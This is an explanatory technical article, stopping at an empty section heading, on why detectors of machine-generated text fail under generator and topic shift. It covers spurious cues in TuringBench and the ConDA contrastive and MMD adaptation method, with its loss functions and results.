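# Domain adaptation for detecting machine-generated text: contrastive, adversarial and residual-subspace methods

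## Why detectors fail on new generators and new topics

A detector is a program that decides whether a person or a language model wrote a given text. A generator is the language model that wrote a machine-generated text. Universities run detectors on student essays, journals on submitted papers, and web platforms on reviews and forum posts. In each case, a mistake can harm a human writer.

Most detectors are classifiers trained on texts of known origin, each labeled human or machine. They work very well on new texts that resemble the training set; *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) reports accuracy above 99%. But the texts people want to check rarely resemble the training set for long, because new language models keep appearing and a detector trained on news articles may be used on recipes or peer reviews. Accuracy then falls, sometimes to chance.

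A domain is a set of texts with one distribution. Domain adaptation is the attempt to make a classifier trained on labelled texts from one domain, the source, work on another, the target. Some papers treat each generator as a domain and others treat each genre as one, so their results are easy to confuse.

### How a trained detector works

The usual detector design goes back to BERT. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) hid 15% of the tokens (words and pieces of words) in a large body of text and trained a neural network to predict them from the context on both sides. Such a network is an encoder, which turns a text into one vector of numbers per token. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) repeated BERT's pretraining with different settings and amounts of data and concluded that the original was significantly undertrained. Its improved encoder became the common starting point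 for detectors.

A classifier needs a single vector, called an embedding, to represent the whole text. BERT places a special marker before the first word, and the output vector at that position serves as the embedding. It has 768 entries in the base-size models. Devlin and colleagues note that this vector does not meaningfully summarize a text before fine-tuning, and some detectors average the vectors of all tokens instead.

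On top of the embedding $h$ sits the classifier head, often a single layer, which turns the vector into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The score is the model's estimate of the probability that the text is machine-generated. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$, and normally every parameter of the encoder as well, to make the cross-entropy small. Over $n$ training texts with labels $y_i$ (1 for machine, 0 for human), that is

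$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

A machine text with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the sum the most. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) used this method at OpenAI in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the output of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and detected text from the largest version of GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy.

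Any property that separates the human training texts from the machine ones can lower the cross-entropy, whether or not it has anything to do with authorship. Ren and colleagues observe formally that many classifiers may separate the training texts perfectly, but not all of them will also separate human text from machine text that has since changed. The training data provide no basis for choosing one that does.

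### Detectors without a trained classifier

Zero-shot detectors use no labelled training texts. They score a text by its probability under a language model, because generators mostly pick likely words and people do so less. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) looks at each word's probability, its rank among the model's predictions, and the model's uncertainty at that point. Under GPT-2, human texts used words outside the top 100 predictions 2.41 times as often as generated texts did. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares a text with about a hundred lightly rewritten versions of itself. Rewriting a machine text tends to lower its probability, because the original sits near a local peak, whereas rewriting a human text can move the probability either way. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaces the rewrites with alternative words sampled at each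 position, and measures how many standard deviations the text's log probability lies above the samples' average. The value is typically around 3 for machine text and close to 0 for human text, and the method runs about 340 times faster than DetectGPT.

Mitchell and colleagues' results on GPT-3 text show the trade-off between the two families of detectors. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random machine-written text higher than a random human-written one. On news, a RoBERTa detector reached 0.92 and DetectGPT 0.84. On answers to biomedical questions, RoBERTa fell to 0.71 while DetectGPT stayed at 0.84.

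Zero-shot detection has its own domain problem. It works best when the scoring model is the one that generated the text, which is rarely possible, and *EAGLE* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) describes most zero-shot methods as highly sensitive to the choice of substitute model. The generator's settings also affect detection. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than six million texts, tested Binoculars, a zero-shot detector that compares how surprising a text is to one language model with how surprising that model's predictions are to a closely related one. On news articles, Binoculars caught every text that GPT-4 generated by choosing the most likely word at each step, but only 0.1% of the texts that Mistral, an open model, generated by sampling words at random with a penalty for repetition.

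### A double space as evidence of humanity

A feature is spurious when it separates the labels in one collection for reasons unrelated to who wrote the texts. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found a very simple one in two popular benchmarks, M4 and the SemEval-2024 shared task that grew out of it. Both include abstracts from the preprint server arXiv. The human abstracts kept the line wrapping of their source files, with a median line of 76 characters, while the machine abstracts came from an API as unwrapped text. As a result, every human abstract contains a double space, but only about 2% of the machine abstracts do. A rule that checks only for two consecutive spaces is 99% accurate on the SemEval abstracts.

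RoBERTa detectors trained on these collections had a macro-F1 of at least 0.996 on held-out abstracts from the same source. (Macro-F1 is an average over the human and machine classes, and a perfect score is 1.) On four other benchmarks of scientific text they scored 0.333, which is what a detector gets on a balanced test set if it gives every text the same label. DeBERTa, an encoder whose tokenizer discards line breaks and repeated spaces, scored only 0.69 and 0.71 on the same held-out abstracts. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy stripped the formatting before training, the average score of the arXiv-trained RoBERTa detectors on the four other benchmarks rose from 0.333 to 0.652.

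That is a real improvement, but 0.652 is still a poor score for a detector. Across all ten collections in the study, cleaning narrowed RoBERTa's gap between familiar and unfamiliar text from 0.32 to 0.22, mostly because the score on familiar text fell by 0.074. The score on unfamiliar text rose by only 0.030. Formatting seems to explain some severe failures but not most of the ordinary ones.

Many of the remaining failures probably come from stylistic features that distinguish human from machine text in one setting but mislead in another. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) built detectors from 30 countable properties of a text, such as vocabulary size and readability. Their F1, a measure of accuracy on the machine class, was 0.97 on one benchmark and 0.80 on another, and performance dropped substantially when they changed the domain or the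 generator. The most influential properties differed markedly between the two benchmarks, and the most useful ones within a benchmark were also the most sensitive to changes in domain, formatting or length. Cleaning the data cannot fix this, because the features reflect real differences between the texts. For example, human and machine abstracts may differ in average word length, but that difference may shrink or reverse in recipes.

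### What changes between training and use

One can picture the human texts and the machine texts as two clouds of points, with the detector's boundary between them.

Generator shift, a change in the model that wrote the machine texts, changes the distribution of machine texts but not that of human texts. A fixed detector with a fixed threshold will therefore flag as many human texts as before, and the added errors will be missed machine texts. In RAID, the larger of OpenAI's GPT-2 detectors caught 96.3% of GPT-2 texts but 33.8% of GPT-4 texts, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of human texts. Changing how the same model samples words can also make a detector fail. Solaiman and colleagues trained a detector on GPT-2 text in which each word came from the model's 40 most likely candidates. It was about 99% accurate on text sampled that way but about 50% accurate, no better than chance,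 on text the same model had sampled from its full vocabulary. Software that rewrites machine text to make it look human deliberately causes a similar shift.

Topic shift, a change in subject or genre, moves both the human and machine clouds. The numbers of missed machine texts and wrongly flagged human texts can then rise together, or one can rise while the other falls. Human writing also changes on its own over the years. This moves only the human cloud, so it changes the false-positive rate, the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags.

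Researchers often change the generator and the topic together without reporting it. A new data set usually comes with its own human texts as well as its own generator, so a drop in accuracy on it could come from either.

### What the developer holds

Methods for coping with shift differ first of all in the data they require.

| Setting | Labelled texts | What the developer has from the target domain |
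|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on the target | Target | Labelled texts |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Source | Unlabelled texts, collected before release |
| Domain generalization | Several sources | Nothing |
| Test-time adaptation | Source, sometimes only one class | The unlabelled texts that users submit |

Supervised training on the target gives a sensible ceiling for the other settings. The floor is the source-only baseline, a detector trained on the source and applied to the target unchanged. A method that uses unlabelled target text has an advantage over one that uses none, so comparing their scores directly is not quite fair. Unsupervised adaptation and test-time adaptation both use unlabelled text, but unsupervised adaptation prepares for a target chosen in advance, while test-time adaptation works on whatever arrives, including text from a generator that did not exist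 when the detector was released.

Two arguments support working without target labels. Bhattacharjee, Kumarage and colleagues (2023) argue in *ConDA* that access to newer generators may be limited or even forbidden, so developers cannot build labelled training sets from them. This is not very convincing for a model with a public interface, since anyone can prompt it and label the output as machine text. Ren and colleagues argue that human text is harder to obtain, because anything from the internet after 2022 may be machine-written, and collecting verified recent human text may require paying writers and checking that they did not use a language model. They add that the operators of a detection service never learn the true origin of the texts people send them.

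### Ranking and threshold

A detector gives each text a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as machine-generated. Only some measures of performance depend on that threshold.

- The detection rate, or recall, is the share of machine texts that the detector flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are machine-generated. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, that is $2PR/(P+R)$. Macro-F1 computes this once with machine text as the class to find and once with human text, and averages the two.
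- Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of human texts that the detector correctly passes.
- AUROC, as above, is the probability that a random machine text outscores a random human text. It needs no threshold.
- The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate comes from choosing the threshold so that, say, 5% of human texts exceed it, and then counting the machine texts that do.

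F1 also depends on the proportion of texts that are machine-written. A detector that catches 90% of machine texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones has a precision of 0.95 when half the texts are machine-written, but 0.49 when one in twenty is.

A detector might give two human texts scores of 0.6 and 0.7, and two machine texts scores of 0.8 and 0.9. Every machine text outscores every human text, so AUROC is 1. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the detector flags all four texts as machine-generated. Recall is 1, precision is 0.5, and F1 is 0.67. Balanced accuracy is 0.5, no better than guessing, and macro-F1 is 0.333, because the detector labels none of the texts as human. At a threshold of 0.75, all of these measures are 1, even though the detector's scores are the same.

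Domain shift can easily produce this pattern. If a new genre raises all scores but keeps their order, the scores still separate human from machine text and only the threshold is wrong. If the shift scrambles the order, no threshold will help. On its own, the score of 0.333 in the double-space experiment could reflect either problem, but the improvement after cleaning suggests that the features were at fault.

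Real detectors show the same gap. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces RAID's false-positive rates at fixed thresholds. At a threshold of 0.5, a detector built on GLTR misflagged 99.3% of human texts, but when Dugan and colleagues set its threshold for a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 62.6% of the machine texts. Raising the threshold does not always solve the problem so easily. A RoBERTa detector trained on ChatGPT text misflagged 15.8% of human texts at 0.5 and 10.4% at 0.95.

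Setting a threshold properly requires only human texts. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) scores $m$ human texts, sorts the scores from low to high, and sets the threshold at the score in position $m-k$, where $k$ is the target false-positive rate times $m$, rounded down. The detector flags any text that scores above the threshold. With 1,000 human texts and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 990th score, which at most ten of those texts can exceed.

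A false-positive rate guaranteed on one set of 1,000 texts is not guaranteed on a new genre. In *NormDetect*, Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) set one threshold per detector on pooled human texts from eight genres, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and then checked each genre separately. For ten of the 17 existing detectors in their main comparison, they could not rule out a rate above 1% in at least one genre. Audits also repeatedly find more false positives among non-native writers of English, according to *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026).

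A detector can have a high AUROC and still fail at low false-positive rates. Suppose 1% of human texts score above every machine text and the other 99% score below every machine text. The AUROC is 0.99, but the detector catches nothing at any false-positive rate under 1%, so it would be useless to a platform that must almost never accuse a human writer.

When a method raises F1 on a new domain, it may have learned features that carry over, or it may only have moved the scores to the correct side of the 0.5 threshold. The second change could be made more easily with a few hundred human-written texts from the target domain. The easiest way to tell the two apart is to compare the method's AUROC with that of the source-only baseline, because AUROC measures ranking and doesn't depend on the threshold.

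## TuringBench: nineteen generators and one kind of text

TuringBench is a public collection of news articles written by people and by 19 generators. It provides most of the data for both ConDA and EAGLE, two early methods for adapting a detector to new generators. Uchendu, Ma and colleagues (2021) described in *TURINGBENCH* how they built the collection and how well detectors of the time performed on it. The collection is suited to studying generator shift, but its texts differ so much in length that even results on generator shift are hard to interpret.

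### Construction

The human texts are news articles, mostly about politics, from CNN, the Washington Post and public data sets on Kaggle. Uchendu and colleagues kept the 130,000 articles that had 200 to 500 words and used 10,000 of them. They prompted every generator with each article's title and a desired word count, so each title has one human text and 19 machine texts. The generators come from ten model families, including OpenAI's GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several families appear in more than one size. *Whodunit?* (2022), a later study of authorship, points out that the shared titles remove differences in topic between the authors.

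Much of the raw output was easy to recognize for trivial reasons. Some generators left end-of-text markers in their articles. Others, required to reach 400 words, repeated one word many times in a row or the last letter of a word dozens of times, and a few used "CNN" heavily. Uchendu and colleagues deleted the markers, reduced each run of repeated words to a single word, dropped every word of more than 20 characters, and removed "CNN" from all articles. Of the 200,000 texts, 168,612 remained, with between 8,121 and 8,854 for each author.

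The benchmark has 19 detection tasks, each pairing the human articles with the output of one generator. It also has one attribution task, in which a classifier must identify which of the 20 authors wrote a text. Training sets hold 70% of the texts, validation sets 10% and test sets 20%. All texts with the same title stay in the same set, so a detector can't benefit from training on the stories it is tested on. To make detection harder, Uchendu and colleagues cut every test text in the 19 detection tasks to half its words but kept the training and validation texts at full length.

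### The scores of 2021

Uchendu and colleagues ran five detectors on the 19 tasks. Three were ready-made: a detector for GROVER, a model that writes news; OpenAI's RoBERTa detector for GPT-2; and GLTR, with a rule that counted a text as human if at least 10% of its words fell outside GPT-2's top 1,000 predictions. Their average F1 scores were 0.56, 0.60 and 0.57. The team fine-tuned the other two, BERT and RoBERTa, on each task's training set, and these did far better. The paper's text gives both averages as 0.85, but its table gives 0.88 for BERT and 0.83 for RoBERTa, which match the individual scores.

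OpenAI's detector had an F1 of 0.99 on text from GPT-1 but only 0.42 on text from GPT-2 XL, the model it was trained to detect. These are probably macro-F1 scores, though the paper does not specify, because the lowest of its 95 scores is 0.35 and a detector that gives every text the same label has a macro-F1 of about 0.33. If so, 0.42 is only a little better than calling every article human. A different threshold would not have helped, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured the detector's AUROC on TuringBench's GPT-2 XL texts at 0.48, which is about chance. Solaiman and colleagues had reported about 95% accuracy on the same model's output, but their texts were of a different genre, and GPT-2's words may also have been sampled differently.

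FAIR_wmt20, a Facebook model from a 2020 news translation contest, was the hardest generator to detect, with an average F1 of 0.49 across the five detectors. GPT-3 was next, at 0.55. These were the newest generators in the collection, and Uchendu and colleagues concluded that they wrote the most human-like text and that detection would become harder as generators improved.

Human judges were close to chance. In one test, crowd workers saw one article at a time, 50 for each generator, and were right 53.5% of the time. Every article was machine-generated, although the workers did not know it, so someone who always answered "machine" would have had a perfect score. In a second test, workers saw a human article and a machine article together and picked out the machine one 51.3% of the time. This figure is more informative, because the share of pairs that people order correctly estimates their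 AUROC.

A fine-tuned RoBERTa attributed full-length texts to the correct one of 20 possible authors 82% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Most of these generators evidently produce text with recognizable traits.

### Only the machine texts change

All 19 detection tasks in TuringBench use the same pool of 8,854 human articles. If a researcher trains a detector on one generator's text and tests it on another's, the machine texts change but the human texts still come from the same outlets and cover the same subjects. This separates generator shift from topic shift.

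The shared human class also makes transfer easier than it would be in practice, because a detector's false-positive rate at a fixed threshold cannot rise from one task to the next. A detector could do well on all 19 tasks by learning what CNN and Washington Post articles look like and calling everything else machine-generated. Such a detector would be dangerous to use on student essays, and this risk would not show up in any TuringBench score.

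Reused human articles also make unsupervised domain adaptation easier on TuringBench. If a developer uses the published training sets, the labelled human articles in the source are largely the same as the unlabelled ones in the target. The detector would then have already seen the labels for roughly half of the "unlabelled" target data. In a real deployment, the human texts in the target would be new.

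Bhattacharjee and colleagues say in *EAGLE* that they used only news-style text because no other kind was widely available from so many generators.

### Length as a cue

ConDA and EAGLE use the same six of the 19 generators. CTRL takes a control code that sets the style, here "News". FAIR_wmt19 is the 2019 predecessor of FAIR_wmt20, and XLM is a model for cross-lingual tasks. The other three are GPT-2 XL, GPT-3 and GROVER_mega, the largest GROVER. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the largest size available for most model families to make detection harder.

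For these generators and FAIR_wmt20, the table gives the average text length before halving and the F1 scores of the two fine-tuned detectors on the halved test texts. The sentence lengths are the average number of words divided by the average number of sentences.

| Author | Words per text | Words per sentence | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 233 | 16 | | |
| CTRL | 398 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
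| XLM | 388 | 92 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| GROVER_mega | 279 | 30 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| FAIR_wmt19 | 221 | 15 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3 | 130 | 26 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 XL | 118 | 29 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| FAIR_wmt20 | 101 | 20 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Uchendu and colleagues removed repeated words and "CNN" because these made some generators easy to identify, but they did not equalize text length. The following inference is based on their published averages, and no experiment in the paper tests it.

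FAIR_wmt20 is the clearest case. Its texts average 101 words with a standard deviation of 28, while the human articles had at least 200 words before cleaning. In the training set, a rule that calls every text under 200 words machine-generated would be nearly perfect, and a detector would need to learn little else. Halving the test texts shortens the human articles to about 116 words, close to the length of a full FAIR_wmt20 text and almost exactly that of a full GPT-2 XL text. A detector that had learned to treat short texts as machine-generated would then flag nearly all the human articles too.

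This would explain why BERT and RoBERTa scored so badly on FAIR_wmt20 even though they had trained on its output. The three ready-made detectors, which had never seen TuringBench's training texts, averaged lower scores on five other generators than on FAIR_wmt20. Its ranking as the most human-like generator therefore depends on BERT and RoBERTa, which may have been relying on length.

The pattern extends beyond FAIR_wmt20. The paper names six generators as the hardest to detect: FAIR_wmt20, GPT-3, and the small, medium, large and XL versions of GPT-2. These are the only six whose texts average under 130 words. BERT's mean F1 is 0.70 on these six and 0.96 on the other 13. Uchendu and colleagues nevertheless concluded that length did not affect performance, except for RoBERTa. Across the 19 generators in their tables, the correlation between average length and F1 is 0.75 for BERT and 0.51 for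 RoBERTa. Leaving out XLM raises RoBERTa's correlation to 0.75.

A comparison within the GPT-2 family supports the same conclusion. The collection includes two GPT-2 models of almost the same size, with 355 million and 344 million parameters, which Uchendu and colleagues ran with different code. BERT's F1 was 0.65 on the first model's texts, which averaged 121 words, and 0.99 on the second's, which averaged 179. It seems unlikely that the first model writes so much more like a person than the second, though the code may also have sampled words differently.

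The low scores may also have a simpler explanation: short texts contain less evidence. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) explains that zero-shot detectors add up evidence token by token, so they have less power on shorter texts, and half a GPT-2 XL text is only about 59 words. A lack of evidence should cause mistakes on both human and machine texts, whereas a misleading length cue should mostly cause false positives on these six tasks. The paper reports only F1 for detection, so its scores cannot show which explanation is right. But the detector in *Is Contrasting All You Need?* (2024) later reached an F1 of 0.999 on the whole detection test set, with all generators pooled, which suggests that the shortened texts contained enough evidence. Pooling also makes length a much poorer cue, because some machine texts are longer than the human ones and others are shorter.

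*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) provides more direct evidence that detectors learn length. Ozaman trained detectors on Kazakh text in which the median length was 153 words for machine passages and 175 for human ones. At the default threshold, a detector built on multilingual DeBERTa wrongly flagged 7.6% of human passages at full length but 24.4% after Ozaman cut them to their first 50 words. Ozaman attributes this increase partly to the difference in length between the training classes. The detector also used cues other than length, since its AUROC was still 0.998 among passages of 120 to 220 words. The length gap is far larger in TuringBench, where GPT-2 XL texts are about half as long as human ones.

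Some later studies control for length. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), in which the machine answers were originally longer, matches each human answer with a machine answer whose word count is within 20% of it. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trims each pair to the same number of tokens. Whether machine text is longer or shorter than human text depends on the generator, and in TuringBench this reverses between domains. A detector trained on XLM can learn that long texts are machine-generated, and one trained on GPT-2 XL can learn the opposite, so moving from one to the other changes the length as well as the generator. An adaptation method might therefore raise the score just by making the detector ignore length, which would help on TuringBench but not much with a new model that writes articles of normal length.

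Cutting long inputs removes only part of the difference in length between human and machine texts. For ConDA, Bhattacharjee and colleagues passed at most 256 tokens (roughly 200 English words) of each text to the detector. This hides most of the difference between human articles and the longer machine texts, but a typical GPT-2 XL or GPT-3 text ends well before the limit.

Text length may also help explain an odd result in the same paper. A RoBERTa detector trained and tested on TuringBench's GPT-3 texts had an AUROC of 0.988 but an F1 of only 0.72. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect that the GPT-3 data are noisy, but noise should have lowered the AUROC too. If they tested on the published half-length texts, a misplaced classification threshold is a better explanation. Length would still not fully explain the low F1, because F1 was 0.92 on the equally short GPT-2 XL texts.

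Halving the texts doesn't remove the difference in sentence length. Texts from XLM and XLNet-large, two of the 19 generators, average 92 and 97 words per sentence, while human articles average 16. BERT's F1 on each generator was 0.9997, but a classifier that only counted full stops might have done almost as well. Voznyuk and Grabovoy recommend reporting, for every benchmark, the score of a simple classifier that uses only surface features such as these. In the scientific benchmarks they audited, such a classifier matched or beat the winners of the corresponding competitions. Uchendu and colleagues reported no such baseline for their detection tasks, though anyone with the data could compute one.

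### Generators up to GPT-3

The strongest generator in the collection is the original GPT-3, which continued a text and was not trained as a chatbot. Hugging Face's *Turing Bench* page lists its last update as October 25, 2022, five weeks before the release of ChatGPT. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) notes that fixed collections age quickly as models, prompts and editing habits change. *OpenTuringBench* (2025) is a later benchmark in the same style, built from open models.

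Bhattacharjee and colleagues had to find newer text outside TuringBench. For ConDA, they prompted ChatGPT with about 9,000 headlines from CNN and the Washington Post, and for EAGLE they did the same with GPT-4 and 2,000 headlines. They took their Claude texts from another group's data set, so the human articles in that test may have changed along with the generator.

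## ConDA: contrastive learning with unlabelled text from the new generator

ConDA (contrastive domain adaptation) trains a detector on labelled text from one generator and unlabelled text from another. Both the labelled source and the unlabelled target also include human-written articles. Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed it for a developer who has plenty of recent articles but does not know which ones a machine wrote. Each generator counts as a domain, so their experiments concern generator shift. They believed they were the first to treat detection as unsupervised domain adaptation.

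ConDA adds two objectives to the ordinary training of a RoBERTa detector. The first keeps a text's embedding stable when a few words change. The second moves the embeddings of source and target texts closer together, so that a boundary learned on the source may also fit the target.

### One training step

Each training step uses 16 articles from the source and 16 from the target. To make an altered copy of each article, a program picks 10% of the words in each sentence and replaces the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs among them with random synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The copy of a labelled article keeps the original's label, since changing a few words does not change whether a person or a machine wrote the article.

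Bhattacharjee and colleagues also considered random word swaps, cropping, paraphrasing and summarization. They tried the alterations in a simple detector on a single domain and kept the one that gave the best detection there. That is an odd criterion for a method meant to work across domains, and another alteration might have transferred better.

A single RoBERTa encoder processes the originals and the copies from both domains. It turns each text into a 768-entry embedding $h$, and a small network with one hidden layer compresses $h$ into a 300-entry vector $z$. The classifier head takes $h$ as input, while the two new losses are computed from $z$. The finished detector needs only the encoder and the head, so ConDA takes more computation than ordinary fine-tuning during training but not in use.

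A possible weakness of this arrangement is that the small network could discard a difference between two generators while $h$ keeps it, so the classifier could still depend on that difference. A plot in the paper does show the two domains mixing more after ConDA training for the transfer from GROVER to CTRL, but ConDA also gained the most on that transfer.

### The contrastive loss

The contrastive loss closely follows one that Ting Chen and colleagues designed for images in 2020. For a text $i$ and its altered copy $j$, it is

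$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(s(z_i,z_j)/t)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(s(z_i,z_k)/t)}$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The temperature $t$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss, and ConDA sets it to 0.5. The sum runs over every other vector in the batch, which for 16 texts and 16 copies is the text's own copy and 30 others.

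Suppose a text has a similarity of 0.9 to its copy, and of 0.2 and 0.1 to two other texts. Dividing by 0.5 gives 1.8, 0.4 and 0.2, whose exponentials are 6.05, 1.49 and 1.22. The copy's share of the total is 6.05/8.76, or 0.69, so the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. If the similarity to the copy fell to 0.5, the loss would rise to 0.69. Training can lower the loss by moving the text's vector towards its copy or away from the other texts.

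The loss is self-supervised, so ConDA can apply it to the unlabelled target texts too. But without labels, it pushes two human articles apart just as it pushes a human article away from a machine one, so on its own it does not train the detector to group machine texts together. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe it as a regularizer that keeps the model from overfitting to the source generator. It probably does this by making the embedding less dependent on exact word choice.

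The contrastive loss doesn't make the embedding less dependent on length. A text and its copy have almost the same number of words and sentences, whereas two different texts often don't, so length helps the encoder match a text with its copy. On TuringBench, where length varies a lot between generators, only the other new loss can discourage the detector from using it.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

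The other new loss is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of embeddings. ConDA maps each vector $z$ to a set of features $\phi(z)$, averages the features over each domain, and measures the distance between the two averages:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(S,T)=\left\|\mu^S-\mu^T\right\|,\qquad \mu^D=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{z\in D}\phi(z)$$

Here $\mu^D$ is the average over the $|D|$ vectors of a domain $D$, which is either the source $S$ or the target $T$.

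For example, suppose embeddings are single numbers, with a human text at 0 and a machine text at 4 in the source, and a human text at 0 and a machine text at 2 in the target. If $\phi(z)=z$, the averages are 2 and 1, so the MMD is 1. Moving the target's machine text to 4 would reduce the MMD to 0, and a boundary at 3 would then separate human from machine text in both domains.

Comparing plain averages isn't enough, though. If both target texts sat at 2, the averages would agree and the MMD would again be 0, even though the target's human and machine texts had become identical. Adding the square as a second feature, $\phi(z)=(z,z^2)$, changes the averages to (2, 8) for the source and (2, 4) for the target, so the MMD is 4. In practice, a kernel, which is a function that compares two vectors directly, makes it possible to use a very large set of such features without listing them. The paper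 does not name the kernel that ConDA uses.

MMD ignores labels, so in general it cannot tell whether the target's machine texts have landed among the source's machine texts or among its human ones. TuringBench makes this much less of a problem. If half of each domain consists of the same human articles, which is roughly the case in the published training sets, their features cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. With $\mu_{\text{machine}}$ for the average features of the machine texts alone, what remains is

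$$\mathrm{MMD}(S,T)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\mu_{\text{machine}}^S-\mu_{\text{machine}}^T\right\|$$

Lowering the MMD then draws the two sets of machine texts together, which is what a detector needs. In the example above, the machine texts were 2 apart and the MMD was 1. A developer whose target has new human texts, or a different share of machine texts, would not have this advantage.

### The full objective

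ConDA adds the losses together:

$$L=\frac{1-\lambda_1}{2}\left(L_{CE}^{S}+L_{CE}^{S'}\right)+\frac{\lambda_1}{2}\left(L_{con}^{S}+L_{con}^{T}\right)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{MMD}(S,T)$$

The cross-entropy losses $L_{CE}^{S}$ and $L_{CE}^{S'}$, computed on the source articles and their altered copies, train the detector to separate human from machine text and to give the same label when a few words change. $L_{con}^{S}$ and $L_{con}^{T}$ are the contrastive losses on the source and the target. Only $L_{con}^{T}$ and the MMD term use the target.

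All the loss terms depend on one another. Giving every text the same vector would bring the MMD to zero, but it would also leave each text's contrastive loss at $\log 31$, or 3.43, and make classification impossible.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 0.5 and $\lambda_2$ to 1, which gives each cross-entropy and contrastive loss a weight of 0.25 and the MMD a weight of 1. They chose these values by testing a few alternatives on four of the 30 transfers they later reported. Scoring those tests requires target labels, but a developer could run similar tests on older generators for which labelled text is available. The tuning doesn't seem to have inflated the results, since the average F1 gain was 20 points on those four transfers and 19 over all 30.

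### Thirty transfers

The main experiment uses each of the six TuringBench generators as the source and each of the other five as the target. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over three training runs, for the source-only baseline and then for ConDA. These must be F1 scores for the machine class, because several are far too low for macro-F1.

| Source | CTRL | FAIR_wmt19 | GPT-2 XL | GPT-3 | GROVER | XLM |
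|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | | 40 → 73 | 77 → 77 | 60 → 81 | 26 → 95 | 81 → 94 |
| FAIR_wmt19 | 93 → 96 | | 90 → 98 | 48 → 89 | 10 → 68 | 77 → 95 |
| GPT-2 XL | 61 → 81 | 83 → 83 | | 87 → 82 | 66 → 92 | 87 → 94 |
| GPT-3 | 61 → 69 | 62 → 63 | 73 → 69 | | 67 → 68 | 73 → 69 |
| GROVER | 22 → 99 | 4 → 27 | 81 → 95 | 74 → 77 | | 87 → 99 |
| XLM | 49 → 78 | 17 → 28 | 51 → 94 | 55 → 87 | 19 → 44 | |
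| Mean for target | 57 → 85 | 41 → 55 | 74 → 87 | 65 → 83 | 38 → 73 | 81 → 90 |

The mean rises from 59 to 79. ConDA improves 25 of the 30 transfers, leaves two unchanged and makes three worse by 4 or 5 points. The largest gain is 77 points, on the transfer from GROVER to CTRL.

Some of the source-only scores are very low. A detector trained on GROVER scored 4 on FAIR_wmt19, which means it caught at most about 4% of the machine texts. ConDA raised the score to 27, a large improvement, but most of the machine texts still went undetected. By contrast, a plain detector trained on FAIR_wmt19 already scored 93 on CTRL, which left little room for improvement.

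With GPT-3 as the source, the detector scored about the same as one that calls every text machine-generated. Its mean F1 over the five targets was 67 before adaptation and 68 after, and its ConDA scores all lie between 63 and 69. Calling every text machine-generated would score 65 on the GROVER test set, for example, which has 1,915 human and 1,763 machine texts by the count of Huang, Qi and Yan (2024) in *Generative AI Authorship Verification based on Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation*.

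### Removing one loss at a time

Bhattacharjee and colleagues removed the losses in turn to see which ones matter, and averaged the results over the five sources for three randomly chosen targets. Each cell gives F1, then AUROC. The paper has no AUROC for the source-only baseline.

| Version | CTRL | FAIR_wmt19 | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only baseline | 57 | 41 | 74 |
| No cross-entropy | 60, 0.53 | 42, 0.49 | 60, 0.48 |
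| No contrastive losses | 63, 0.90 | 44, 0.69 | 85, 0.96 |
| No MMD | 70, 0.78 | 40, 0.63 | 65, 0.85 |
| Full ConDA | 85, 0.94 | 55, 0.81 | 87, 0.97 |

The full method is best in every column, and removing the MMD lowers AUROC more than removing the contrastive losses does. Without the MMD, ConDA has a lower F1 than the source-only baseline on two of the three targets. On GPT-2 XL, the contrastive losses add almost nothing. The version without them is close to the older approach of adapting by MMD alone, and is the closest the paper comes to including a competing adaptation method.

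The version without cross-entropy never uses a label, so its AUROC is at chance. Its F1 on CTRL is still 60, higher than the source-only detector's 57, so F1 alone is a poor guide to whether any of these detectors has learned something useful.

ConDA trains its classifier on both the originals and the altered copies, while the source-only baseline apparently trains only on the originals. No version keeps the copies but drops both the contrastive losses and the MMD, so some of the improvement over the baseline could come from synonym replacement, which needs no target text.

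### Good ranking, bad threshold

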